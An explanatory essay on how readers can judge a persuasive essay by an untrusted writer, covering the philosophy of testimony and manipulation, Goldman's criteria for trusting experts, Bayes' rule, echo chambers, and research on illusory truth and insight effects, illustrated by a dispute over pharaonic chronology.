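# How far to trust a persuasive essay, and how to resist manipulation by its writer

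## The problem of being convinced by a writer you would not have chosen

A persuasive essay is meant to convince readers of something they doubted or had never thought about. How readers should respond to one is an old question in several fields. Philosophers study when a person may believe something on another's word and where fair persuasion becomes manipulation. Psychologists study what makes people accept what they read. Probability theory gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

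Suppose a reader with no training in ancient history comes across a long online essay about the dates of the pharaohs. The author argues that the standard chronology is wrong by two centuries because two dynasties that textbooks place in sequence actually ruled at the same time. The prose is fluent, the evidence is plentiful, and by the end the reader is convinced. Then the reader looks up the author and finds someone they would not have gone to for guidance on Egypt, with no training in the field and a string of essays on other things the experts supposedly got wrong.

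Something very like this happened to Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he recalls reading pseudohistory when young, and finding Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* so plainly right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they demolished the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds. He felt sure at every turn, and he can't have been right at every turn. (He ended by refusing to be moved by arguments in that field at all, the policy that gave his essay its title.)

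### What the reader can check, and what rests on the author's word

An essay mixes inferences with assertions. Suppose a writer on ancient Egypt claims that two dynasties overlapped by 200 years, so everything before them happened 200 years later than in the textbook chronology. The step from the overlap to the later dates is an inference, and the reader can check it without knowing anything about Egypt. The writer also claims that a certain temple inscription names a king from each dynasty as living at the same time. That is an assertion, and unless the reader can find the inscription and read hieroglyphs, they have only the writer's word for it. A reader who follows every step and finds no mistake has checked only the inferences, but can easily feel they have checked the whole essay.

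Philosophers call such an assertion testimony, meaning that it is offered for others to believe partly on the speaker's word, in court or elsewhere. Dormandy (2020), in the *Introduction* to a collection on trust, notes that a hearer's evidence in these cases is about the speaker rather than the subject, since a hearer with enough evidence about the subject wouldn't need the speaker. The author's identity therefore doesn't affect whether a step in the essay's argument is valid, but a reader's reason to believe the claim about the inscription depends on the author's knowledge and honesty.

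Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* credits C. A. J. Coady with an influential definition, on which a statement is testimony only if the speaker has the competence or credentials to make it truly. The chronology essay might contain no testimony by that definition. Elizabeth Fricker's broader definition puts no such restriction on the speaker, which makes it more useful to a reader who doesn't yet know whether the author is competent.

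Epistemic trust means relying on someone as a source of belief without checking everything they say. Many philosophers separate trust from mere reliance, and Dormandy repeats a common example. Immanuel Kant supposedly left his house at such regular times that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on him, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept. People can also rely on testimony without trusting the person who gives it, for instance when a witness tells the truth only to shorten their own sentence. So a reader can rely on an author they don't trust, provided they can see why that author would get this particular thing right.

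The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust holds that the more a person monitors someone, the less they trust them, at least past a certain threshold. Some philosophers in Dormandy's survey go further, holding that weighing evidence about a speaker destroys the trust that made belief reasonable. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) take nearly the opposite view in *Epistemic Vigilance*, writing that vigilance is the opposite only of blind trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people stroll without fear of collision because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. Their view suits a stranger's essay better, because the reader and author have no relationship for checking to damage.

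A reader who is only half on guard may also absorb false claims. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told participants that they would be learning words of the Hopi language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted while the signal appeared tended later to remember false sentences as true, and Gilbert concluded that the mind accepts first and examines afterwards. Sperber and colleagues doubt this, because it makes no difference to anybody whether a Monishna is a star. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. The reader of the chronology essay may still be vulnerable, though, because the length of an obscure pharaoh's reign matters little to someone who doesn't study Egypt.

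Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether a hearer needs positive grounds for believing a speaker. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say yes, and add that these grounds can't themselves rest on testimony. Otherwise, they argue, a person could justifiably believe any random blogger. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless something counts against it. They can point to a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions and seems justified in believing the answer. The dispute hardly matters for the reader of the chronology essay, because neither side would let the reader settle the question on the author's word alone. The reader has no positive grounds for relying on the author about inscriptions, and the author's record of quarrels with experts is a reason for doubt.

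### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does with words, whether through good reasons or other means. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall defines persuading as offering reasons, or prompting reflection on them, to change a belief through the other person's rational appreciation of those reasons. Marshall adds that some psychologists also count techniques that involve no reasons, such as the associations advertisers build around a product. The wider sense fits a reader who has just finished an essay, because they know that their mind has changed but not yet what changed it.

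Manipulation is influence that works by tricking, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgment. This definition combines three rival accounts, none of which covers everything people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) tests each account against ordinary cases.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be an example if it worked the way people imagine, which it probably doesn't, because the message would change what someone buys without entering their deliberation. A popular version of this account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but that excludes nagging, a standard example of manipulation, since a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include too much, because anyone who dresses up for a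 job interview would count as a manipulator.

The trickery account does better with Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, baseless suspicions and unwarranted jealousy. On this account, a trick can cause a faulty emotion or pattern of attention as well as a false belief. The account has more difficulty with emotional blackmail, because a friend who threatens to sulk unless they get their way, and really will sulk, has misled nobody.

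The pressure account places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. It works best for emotional blackmail. In an early statement of it, the ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to keep the doctor happy. The account doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without penalizing him for disbelief. Most writers who describe manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

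Philosophers have tried to combine these accounts of manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation is either deception or playing on a person's weakness, which covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Robert Noggle has recently answered that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation has no definition and that we can only judge how closely something resembles clear cases. Anne Barnhill makes the most practical suggestion in the literature. She argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying which feature of an influence made someone complain and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem.

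An essay that manipulates its readers usually does so through some sort of trick. Writers have few ways to pressure readers they have never met, though remarking that only the gullible still believe the textbooks does apply a little pressure. The trick need not involve a falsehood. Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that a writer can manipulate readers with sound arguments alone by withholding relevant evidence.

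Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether manipulators must know that the reasons they offer are bad. Some, such as Claudia Mills, say they must, while others say the reasons need only be bad. By Mills's standard, a crank who sincerely believes every word about the overlapping dynasties manipulates nobody, yet the reader ends up with the same false belief. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticizes the trickery account more broadly. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless, using whatever method works without caring whether it shows the other person any real reasons. Many essayists who have never deliberately lied fit that description. An author who means well can therefore still mislead readers and, on Klenk's account, manipulate them.

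### Three reasons for not choosing a writer

A reader can have at least three reasons for not choosing a writer. The writer may be unreliable, may have interests opposed to the reader's, or may want to change what the reader values. How the reader should respond depends on the reason.

An unreliable author gets things wrong without meaning to. The chronology essay might be by an enthusiastic hobbyist who misreads inscriptions, for example. Incompetence is in general a smaller worry than it sounds, because, as Sperber and colleagues observe, other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people. But a hobbyist writing about hieroglyphs may well be wrong more often than average. The reader can keep the inferences that hold up and check the assertions in a better source. A few spot checks are informative because honest mistakes fall more or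 less anywhere. If three footnotes out of ten turn out to be wrong, the ones the reader hasn't checked are in doubt as well.

The author might instead be a capable scholar paid by a government whose claim to some disputed territory would gain from the new dates. Spot checks work much worse on this author, who may get every footnote right and put all the slant into the choice of what to mention. Sperber and colleagues think that interests and honesty, far more than competence, are the major problem with believing what others say. In their account, the audience wants true and relevant information, while the communicator wants to affect the audience and so has reason to pick whatever is most likely to do that, true or not. The reader needs to ask what an opponent of this author would have brought up, and then read an opponent. The author's skill shouldn't reassure the reader, because a skilled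 advocate is harder to catch. But the reader needn't reject everything. Sperber and colleagues also note that when truth and falsehood would serve a communicator equally well, truth is generally easier to manage, so the scholar has little reason to lie about anything that doesn't bear on the territory.

A writer who wants to change the reader's values presents a stranger problem, because the essay may contain no false statements and leave out no relevant facts. In a half-joking blog post, *Warning* (2013), the programmer David MacIver admits to something like this, using rhetorical tricks such as a "we" that gets readers to identify with the author before they have agreed to anything. MacIver's stated aim is for readers to freely make the decisions MacIver would have ordered them to make. MacIver thinks it is close to impossible to argue people out of a strong conviction, and hopes instead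 to leave them with a memorable idea that grows later, when some experience reminds them of it. MacIver also says that fairness is for games, and that the world's problems aren't a game. MacIver offers no evidence that the method works, but many authors must have the same aim without saying so.

Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* compares trusting someone in this deeper way to putting on their glasses, ready to see what reality looks like through them. That can change a reader's outlook without adding a single fact. If the chronology essay's main effect is to leave the reader with a settled contempt for universities, looking up the inscriptions won't undo it. The reader has to ask whether they would have welcomed the change, given what they cared about before reading, and whether they can now justify it without relying on the author. Philosophers disagree about how much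 an author's word should count here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on testimony describe pessimists, who see something wrong with taking moral views on another person's say-so, and optimists, who think it no worse than taking facts that way. Refusing every change of values would still be a mistake, since people sometimes come away from a book with better ones.

All three reasons can apply to one author. The hobbyist may also have a book to sell and a grudge against professors, and the reader then has to deal with each one separately.

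### Bayes' rule in odds form

Whichever reason applies, the reader still has to decide how far to move. The standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking the new evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is a single multiplication:

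posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI, works through a medical case in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016). A population has one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds that a patient is sick are 1:4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3:1. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability of three in seven, or about 43%.

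Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. The test is positive for 18 of the sick patients and 24 of the healthy ones, so 18 of the 42 people who test positive are sick. A positive result more than doubles the probability of illness, from 20% to about 43%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

People who hear that a test catches 90% of cases tend to expect a positive result to mean a much higher chance of disease, because they forget that 30% of healthy patients also test positive. If the test came back positive for 90% of healthy patients too, the likelihood ratio would be 1:1, and a positive result would leave the odds unchanged at 1:4.

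## Deciding which writers to let persuade you

A reader who finishes a convincing essay would like to know how often its author convinces people of things that aren't true, much as a doctor reading a positive result needs to know how often the test comes back positive for healthy patients. Many people would object that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, so bringing up the author is just a way to avoid dealing with the argument.

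A reader can judge some arguments without trusting the writer. Euclid proved that no finite list of prime numbers can be complete. If you multiply together all the primes on the list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so any prime that does divide it is missing from the list. A reader who follows those steps has the same reason to accept the conclusion no matter who wrote them. Sperber and colleagues say that proofs are believable even from an untrustworthy source, and so is a claim to know a little French when the speaker backs it up with a sentence of French.

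Few essays can be checked as fully as Euclid's proof. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) divides what an expert says into esoteric statements, which belong to the field and which a novice can't check, and exoteric statements, which a novice can. The claim about the temple inscription is esoteric. Goldman adds that novices struggle to judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Even if the inscription names both kings, whether they reigned together might depend on whether temple scribes ever named dead kings beside living ones, and only someone who has read a lot of inscriptions would know. The essay's writer has also chosen which inscriptions to mention and what question to ask about them, and a reader can't discover the alternatives by studying the essay more closely.

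Who the author is affects how much reason you have to believe a claim, as two of Goldman's examples show. If a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, you have far more reason to believe it if you recognize the speaker as a mathematics professor than if the speaker is a nine-year-old. In the second example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A reader who discovers that the chronology essay's author can't read hieroglyphs is in much the same position.

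### Watching the source and the content

People do some of this sorting without deciding to. Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people, some by monitoring the source and others by monitoring the content.

A reliable source has to be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. In Sperber and colleagues' example, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Keeping track of this takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. In one experiment they describe, participants judged faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The quick and slow judgments of trustworthiness correlated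 at 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness. This shows that the snap judgments were consistent with the slower ones, but not that either were accurate. People are poor at spotting lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old.

Someone reading an essay has less to go on than that, usually just the writer's prose style and reputation. Reputations are fairly informative in a small group whose members have dealt with the person and can compare notes. In larger groups, Sperber and colleagues warn, people often accept and repeat a reputation only because others do.

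Vigilance towards content works by checking new claims against old beliefs. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and sometimes the new claim contradicts one of them. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, people reject the claim. If they thought Gil was in his early twenties and he says he is 29, they correct their belief. When they are confident in both the source and the old belief, they have to trust one or the other less.

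This check takes little effort because it uses only the beliefs that came to mind anyway, but it works only if you already know something about the subject. An Egyptologist who reads that the dynasties overlapped will immediately think of foreign kings who wrote to the pharaohs, and wonder whether those kings' dates would have to move too. A reader who knows nothing about Egypt won't notice any contradiction, and may wrongly take that as a sign that the essay is sound.

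Sperber and colleagues also argue that people reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate what others say. A speaker whose audience won't take their word for something can try to show that it follows from things the audience already accepts. If reasoning serves these purposes, that would explain why people are so good at finding support for their own side. This bias does little harm when people who disagree talk it over and want the right answer, because each side looks for its own reasons and scrutinizes the other's. A reader alone with an essay gets one side's reasons and has to do all the scrutinizing.

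### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. Socrates raises a version of this question in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the rivals give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. He mostly has two recognized experts in mind. The reader of the chronology essay is instead choosing between a blogger without credentials and the textbooks, which changes how much each kind of evidence is worth.

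A novice who can't judge the arguments in a debate can sometimes still see who is doing better. If one expert rebuts all the evidence the other offers, and the other never rebuts anything in return, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably take that as a sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject. An essay on its own can't provide this evidence, even if its author answers imagined objections. The reader needs an exchange in which a specialist replied and the blogger responded. Even then, the reader needs some knowledge to tell an answer from a change of subject. When Scott Alexander read several rounds of the dispute over Velikovsky, whoever had spoken last always seemed to him to have won.

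Agreement is worth less than it looks if the people who agree aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Ten thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for the pair of them is

ratio for X alone × (probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if it is false)

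Suppose X's belief has a ratio of 3:1. A blind follower agrees with X every time, whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement multiplies the ratio by 1 and the total stays at 3:1. The total also stays at 3:1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. But if Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by 2 and the total rises to 6:1. Y might manage this by examining the evidence separately, or by looking hard for flaws in X's reasons.

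David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who defined testimony) objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The size of a guru's following would be evidence about the guru if each follower had good, separate reasons for choosing this guru over others. The arithmetic allows for that, since such followers would be more likely to agree with someone who is right. But few bloggers' admirers have chosen so carefully. A hundred enthusiastic comments under the chronology essay should barely increase the reader's trust in it, while one Egyptologist who set out to refute it and gave up should increase that trust a lot.

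Agreement among the textbooks also counts for less, because specialists have often learned from the same teachers. Goldman still thinks it reasonable to presume some independence among scientists, who can be expected to criticize one another.

How much a blogger's lack of credentials matters depends on the field. Examiners award credentials to people who have mastered the field's methods and accept what the field takes to be its basic facts. The lack of a degree is therefore a reason to doubt that the blogger can read Egyptian inscriptions. It is a weaker reason to doubt the blogger's unorthodox conclusion, since even a competent dissenter might struggle to get examiners to approve it. Credentials can also be weak evidence of expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, in which many people had credentials but their expertise was very much in doubt. Mizrahi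 goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. That may be a good reason to be wary of an Egyptologist's hunches, but it is no reason to think that an amateur translates hieroglyphs as well as a professional.

A writer's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. (Some of the gap could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.) Bloggers have interests too, even with no grants to protect or colleagues to please. One who has built a readership by showing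 that experts are wrong would lose some of it by concluding that the textbooks were about right. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then its members will vouch for one another's mistakes. Bloggers who disagree with experts often allege such a bias, and a novice has little way of telling when they are right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that novices can use them even if they can't judge answers in the field themselves, because a statement that only specialists can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repairer leaves. Someone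 who keeps getting such things right, especially when there were thousands of possible wrong answers, must know something. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can also give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend.

A blogger can build a track record without anyone's permission by making dated predictions and leaving them up. There are few chances to do this in ancient chronology because the events are long over, though a blogger could predict what the next dig or laboratory dating will show. A good record on elections would be little reason to trust the blogger on chronology, because skill at forecasting votes has little to do with reading inscriptions.

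### Who gets the easy things wrong

In *Trying to convince people you're right is underrated*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) suggests a test that readers can apply immediately, which is to notice who casually makes false statements about things that are easy to verify and stop listening to them. He observes that anyone who thinks about policy has to defer to other people on some questions, and that many choose whom to believe by asking who is on their side. He thinks this is a mistake because a huge share of the people who hold any popular view hold it for bad reasons.

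Yglesias's example comes from the argument over AI regulation, where the conservative commentator Erick Erickson posted in September 2026 that the people who once spread doom about nuclear power had moved on to the climate and then to AI. Yglesias replied that many of the people worried about AI belong to the effective altruist community, which has for years been on bad terms with the climate movement because it rejected the movement's more apocalyptic claims. Yglesias doesn't condemn anyone for a single mistake, and admits to having made some. The writers to avoid are those who carry on after better-informed people tell them they are wrong.

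The test has an advantage over credentials and past predictions, because carelessness probably carries over from one subject to another better than knowledge does. A writer who didn't take a minute to look up a date is unlikely to have been scrupulous with the inscriptions. But failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Suppose that careful writers make an easily checked error in one essay out of 20, and careless ones in one out of two. An essay with an error then favours carelessness by 10:1, while a clean essay favours care by only 95:50, or less than 2:1. It takes about five clean essays to reach 25:1, if they are independent. The test is also useless against someone like the government's paid scholar, whose footnotes may all be correct.

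Yglesias's own example also shows how easily the test can go wrong. Someone unfamiliar with two movements couldn't work out in a minute whether they contain the same people. Yglesias had followed both for years and knew the answer, which most readers would have to take on trust. The test works better on things like dates, quotations and published figures, which readers can check for themselves.

### What a reader consents to

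Some philosophers think that persuasion can wrong people even when the persuader is correct and gives good reasons. Marshall argues this about political beliefs. The argument assumes that people keep many of these beliefs largely for personal reasons, and that they or those around them treat the same beliefs as a sign of their good judgment. Marshall borrows an example from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but they could lose their friends by holding a view their friends reject.

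Anyone who tries to change such a belief has three options. They can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive, because the other person may depend on the community that the belief holds together. They can bring those reasons into the open, which is uncivil, because few people would enjoy hearing that they worry about the climate mainly to fit in with their colleagues. Or they can quietly work around the reasons, which is manipulative. Marshall's example of the third option is a method that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested, in which door-to-door canvassers swapped stories with voters and avoided judging them. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes towards transgender people and undocumented immigrants by several percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. Marshall supports the canvassers' goals but notes that they seemed open-minded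 when they weren't, and didn't mention their training.

All this is prima facie disrespectful, but other facts can defeat the charge. Good consequences can outweigh the disrespect, though the persuader may still owe an apology. Fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect altogether.

Other philosophers see more respect in persuasion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats giving people reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognizing that they can reason. Tsai takes a middle position in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, arguing that giving reasons becomes insulting when it comes from distrust of the other person's ability to weigh them. Bondy (2024) replies that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is because it interferes with someone's inquiry for the good of their own understanding. A comment on Tsai's article, *Rational Persuasion,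 Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. If that is correct, an essay is among the most innocent forms of persuasion, because nobody has to read it. The reader can stop halfway or leave to look something up, which is awkward with a canvasser at the door.

Marshall's argument barely applies to the essay about the pharaohs, since few people's friendships depend on the dates of a dynasty. It does apply to essays about politics, and Marshall extends it to some religious disputes. Someone who opens an essay whose title says the textbooks are wrong has agreed to hear a case against them, probably a one-sided one. Marshall closes by hoping that readers knew what they were in for when they started, but people can't consent to what they don't know about. Even when they do consent, a persuader can go too far. Marshall imagines someone who believes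 the moon landing was faked and sits in public behind a sign inviting passers-by to change their mind. A skilled persuader who then dismantled that person's whole view of the world, ignoring signs of distress, could still be guilty of insensitivity. Readers of an essay that looks like neutral history but argues for a cause haven't given even the consent that the person with the sign gave.

It is even harder for readers to consent to hidden techniques, because explaining a technique tends to spoil it. Marshall cites research in which stories about health became less persuasive once the audience noticed the intent to persuade. Readers can ask of any essay whether it would still persuade them if the author had explained its techniques at the start. Euclid's proof would, but the "we" that David MacIver uses to get readers on his side probably works less well on readers who know why he uses it.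 An author whose essay passes this test has treated the reader fairly, but may still have the facts wrong.

### Choosing without building an echo chamber

The main objection to choosing who may persuade you is that you will choose people who agree with you. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two possible results. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Someone who got all their news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics might hear everything about new opera and miss their country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so they may hear the other side and dismiss it. Exposure to outside arguments can burst a bubble, but it does little to an echo chamber and can even strengthen it.

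Bubbles also make people overconfident. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for far less, even if they all reached the view independently. Goldman's arithmetic gives the same result. If you admit only people who favour the diet, the probability that a member favours it is 1 whether or not it works. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the members' agreement adds no evidence that the diet works.

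Echo chambers have a further defence, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential pre-emption. Nguyen's toy example is a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make them deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders deny it, the leader's prediction comes true, which gives the followers some reason to trust the leader more.

Advice about resisting manipulative writers can have the same effect. If readers have learned that clever outsiders will write convincing essays against the truth, each convincing essay from an outsider will seem to confirm the warning, and the more persuasive it is, the more they will distrust its author. Readers can use the warning safely only if they apply it equally to writers on their own side.

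The strength of choosing writers by their record on checkable matters, whatever they conclude, is that their agreement on other matters is some evidence for what they agree on. Dropping people for misquoting a document doesn't guarantee that those who remain will agree about anything else. The rule also doesn't require anyone to accept a core set of beliefs. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber includes such a requirement.

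The rule can still fail for readers in an echo chamber, who will check claims against the sources the echo chamber trusts and sincerely conclude that outsiders are constantly wrong. Nguyen stresses that people in this position can follow good habits of inquiry and be led further astray. The remedy is to judge writers on matters where both sides accept the same check, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited book. People also tend to look harder for errors in essays they dislike, so a reader who checks three claims by an opponent should check three by a favourite writer, chosen in the same way.

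Choosing accurate writers doesn't ensure good coverage either, since Nguyen's professors of aesthetics were all reliable. The reader also has to look for accurate writers who disagree with one another. If every writer who passes the test holds the same view of a disputed question, the evidence may be that lopsided, but the reader should look for the most careful person on the other side before concluding that it is.

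The essay on the chronology of the pharaohs is one of a string by the same writer about things the experts supposedly got wrong. Some of the others probably concern subjects the reader knows or can easily look up. If those essays are accurate, and the writer has corrected the mistakes that critics pointed out, the pharaoh essay deserves a proper check. If the writer misquotes sources and repeats the misquotations after being corrected, the reader can ignore everything in the pharaoh essay that depends on the writer's word.

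## Finding out what in a text is convincing you

Suppose the pharaoh essay's writer turns out to have a decent record, so the essay deserves a proper check. What the reader should check depends on what changed their mind. If it was the inscription, they can look into it. If it was the writer's exciting account of discovering it, they would probably have been just as convinced had the textbook dates been right, and by Bayes' rule a conviction like that is no evidence that the dates are wrong.

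People can't easily tell which feature of a text convinced them by asking themselves. Psychologists instead change one feature at a time and see whether belief changes. Most of the effects they have found are small, and a few have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### Ease and repetition

Processing fluency is how easily someone reads and understands a text. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in colors that stood out well (blue or red), and others were in colors that were harder to see (green, yellow or light blue). The students called the easily read statements true more often, but only by about 0.13 standard deviations.

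In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the colour contrast of statements in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't believe them any more than the others. After pooling these results with earlier ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of legibility on belief may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Readers probably don't need to worry that an essay's font is persuading them.

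Repetition has a larger effect and much better evidence behind it. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge a mixture of those statements and new ones, and tend to rate the familiar ones as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the suspiciously large effects in small studies, repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations. It was no weaker when the repeated statement was reworded, which matters because essayists rarely repeat a thesis word for word.

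The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat ease as a sign of truth. They may have learned to do so because it usually works. Unkelbach, in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, put people through a learning phase in which the easily read statements tended to be false. Afterwards they rated familiar statements as less true than new ones. (Whether good writing really does go with truth is a separate dispute.)

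Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that knowing the right answer often didn't protect people from being swayed by a false statement. Reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it, even people who could name the kilt when asked. Fazio calls this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect". In *Fact or Fake?* (2020), Fazio warns against the comforting belief that misinformation only fools people who are less intelligent or vote for another party.

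Researchers still disagree about how far knowledge helps. Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what happens when someone judges a statement. Let F be the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", K the probability that they retrieve the right answer from memory, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If the statement is false, the probability that they call it true is

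ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)(F + (1 − F)G)

Suppose someone has a 95% chance of knowing that a statement is false, and a 50% chance of calling it true if they have to guess. Suppose also that repetition raises the chance that they judge the statement by how easy it is to process from 10% to 30%. If they rely on ease before checking what they know, the chance that they call the statement true rises from 12% to 32%. If they check what they know first, it stays at about 3%.

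The 2015 data favoured the model in which ease comes first. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) shows that this comparison was flawed, because the data couldn't pin down all the quantities in the rival model. When the models were repaired, the older data didn't clearly favour either one. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell the models apart, then favoured the one in which knowledge comes first. So firm knowledge probably protects people better than the title of the 2015 paper suggests. That is little help to the reader of the pharaoh essay, who has no firm knowledge to use.

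Judging each claim when you first meet it, by asking whether it's true and how the author would know, does seem to help. In the studies where participants rated the truth of statements at first sight, Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.10, which might be zero. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes this as behaving like a fact-checker. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, so resolving to be careful isn't enough. The protection from judging each claim may also wear off after about two days.

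A reader can see how much an essay relies on repetition by marking every place where the thesis appears, then crossing out the ones that bring no new evidence. An essay whose thesis is that two dynasties overlapped might mention the overlap a dozen times and give evidence for it twice.

### Moments of insight

A good essay often poses a puzzle and then solves it, and the solution gives the reader a small jolt of pleasure and certainty. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, describes an experiment by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, published in 2020, that produced this jolt artificially. Participants read 26 statements, half of them true, and had 20 seconds to unscramble an anagram in each. One was "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea" (Indonesia), which is false because the islands belong to Australia. People rated both true and false statements as truer when they had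 solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution came with an "aha!", even though solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement is true.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated this with claims nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. On a scale from 1 to 12, participants rated the claims 7.21 on average when they reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. A second sample gave almost the same result. People given anagrams to solve also rated the claims higher than people who read the finished sentences. Since an anagram makes a sentence harder to read, this suggests that ease isn't all that matters.

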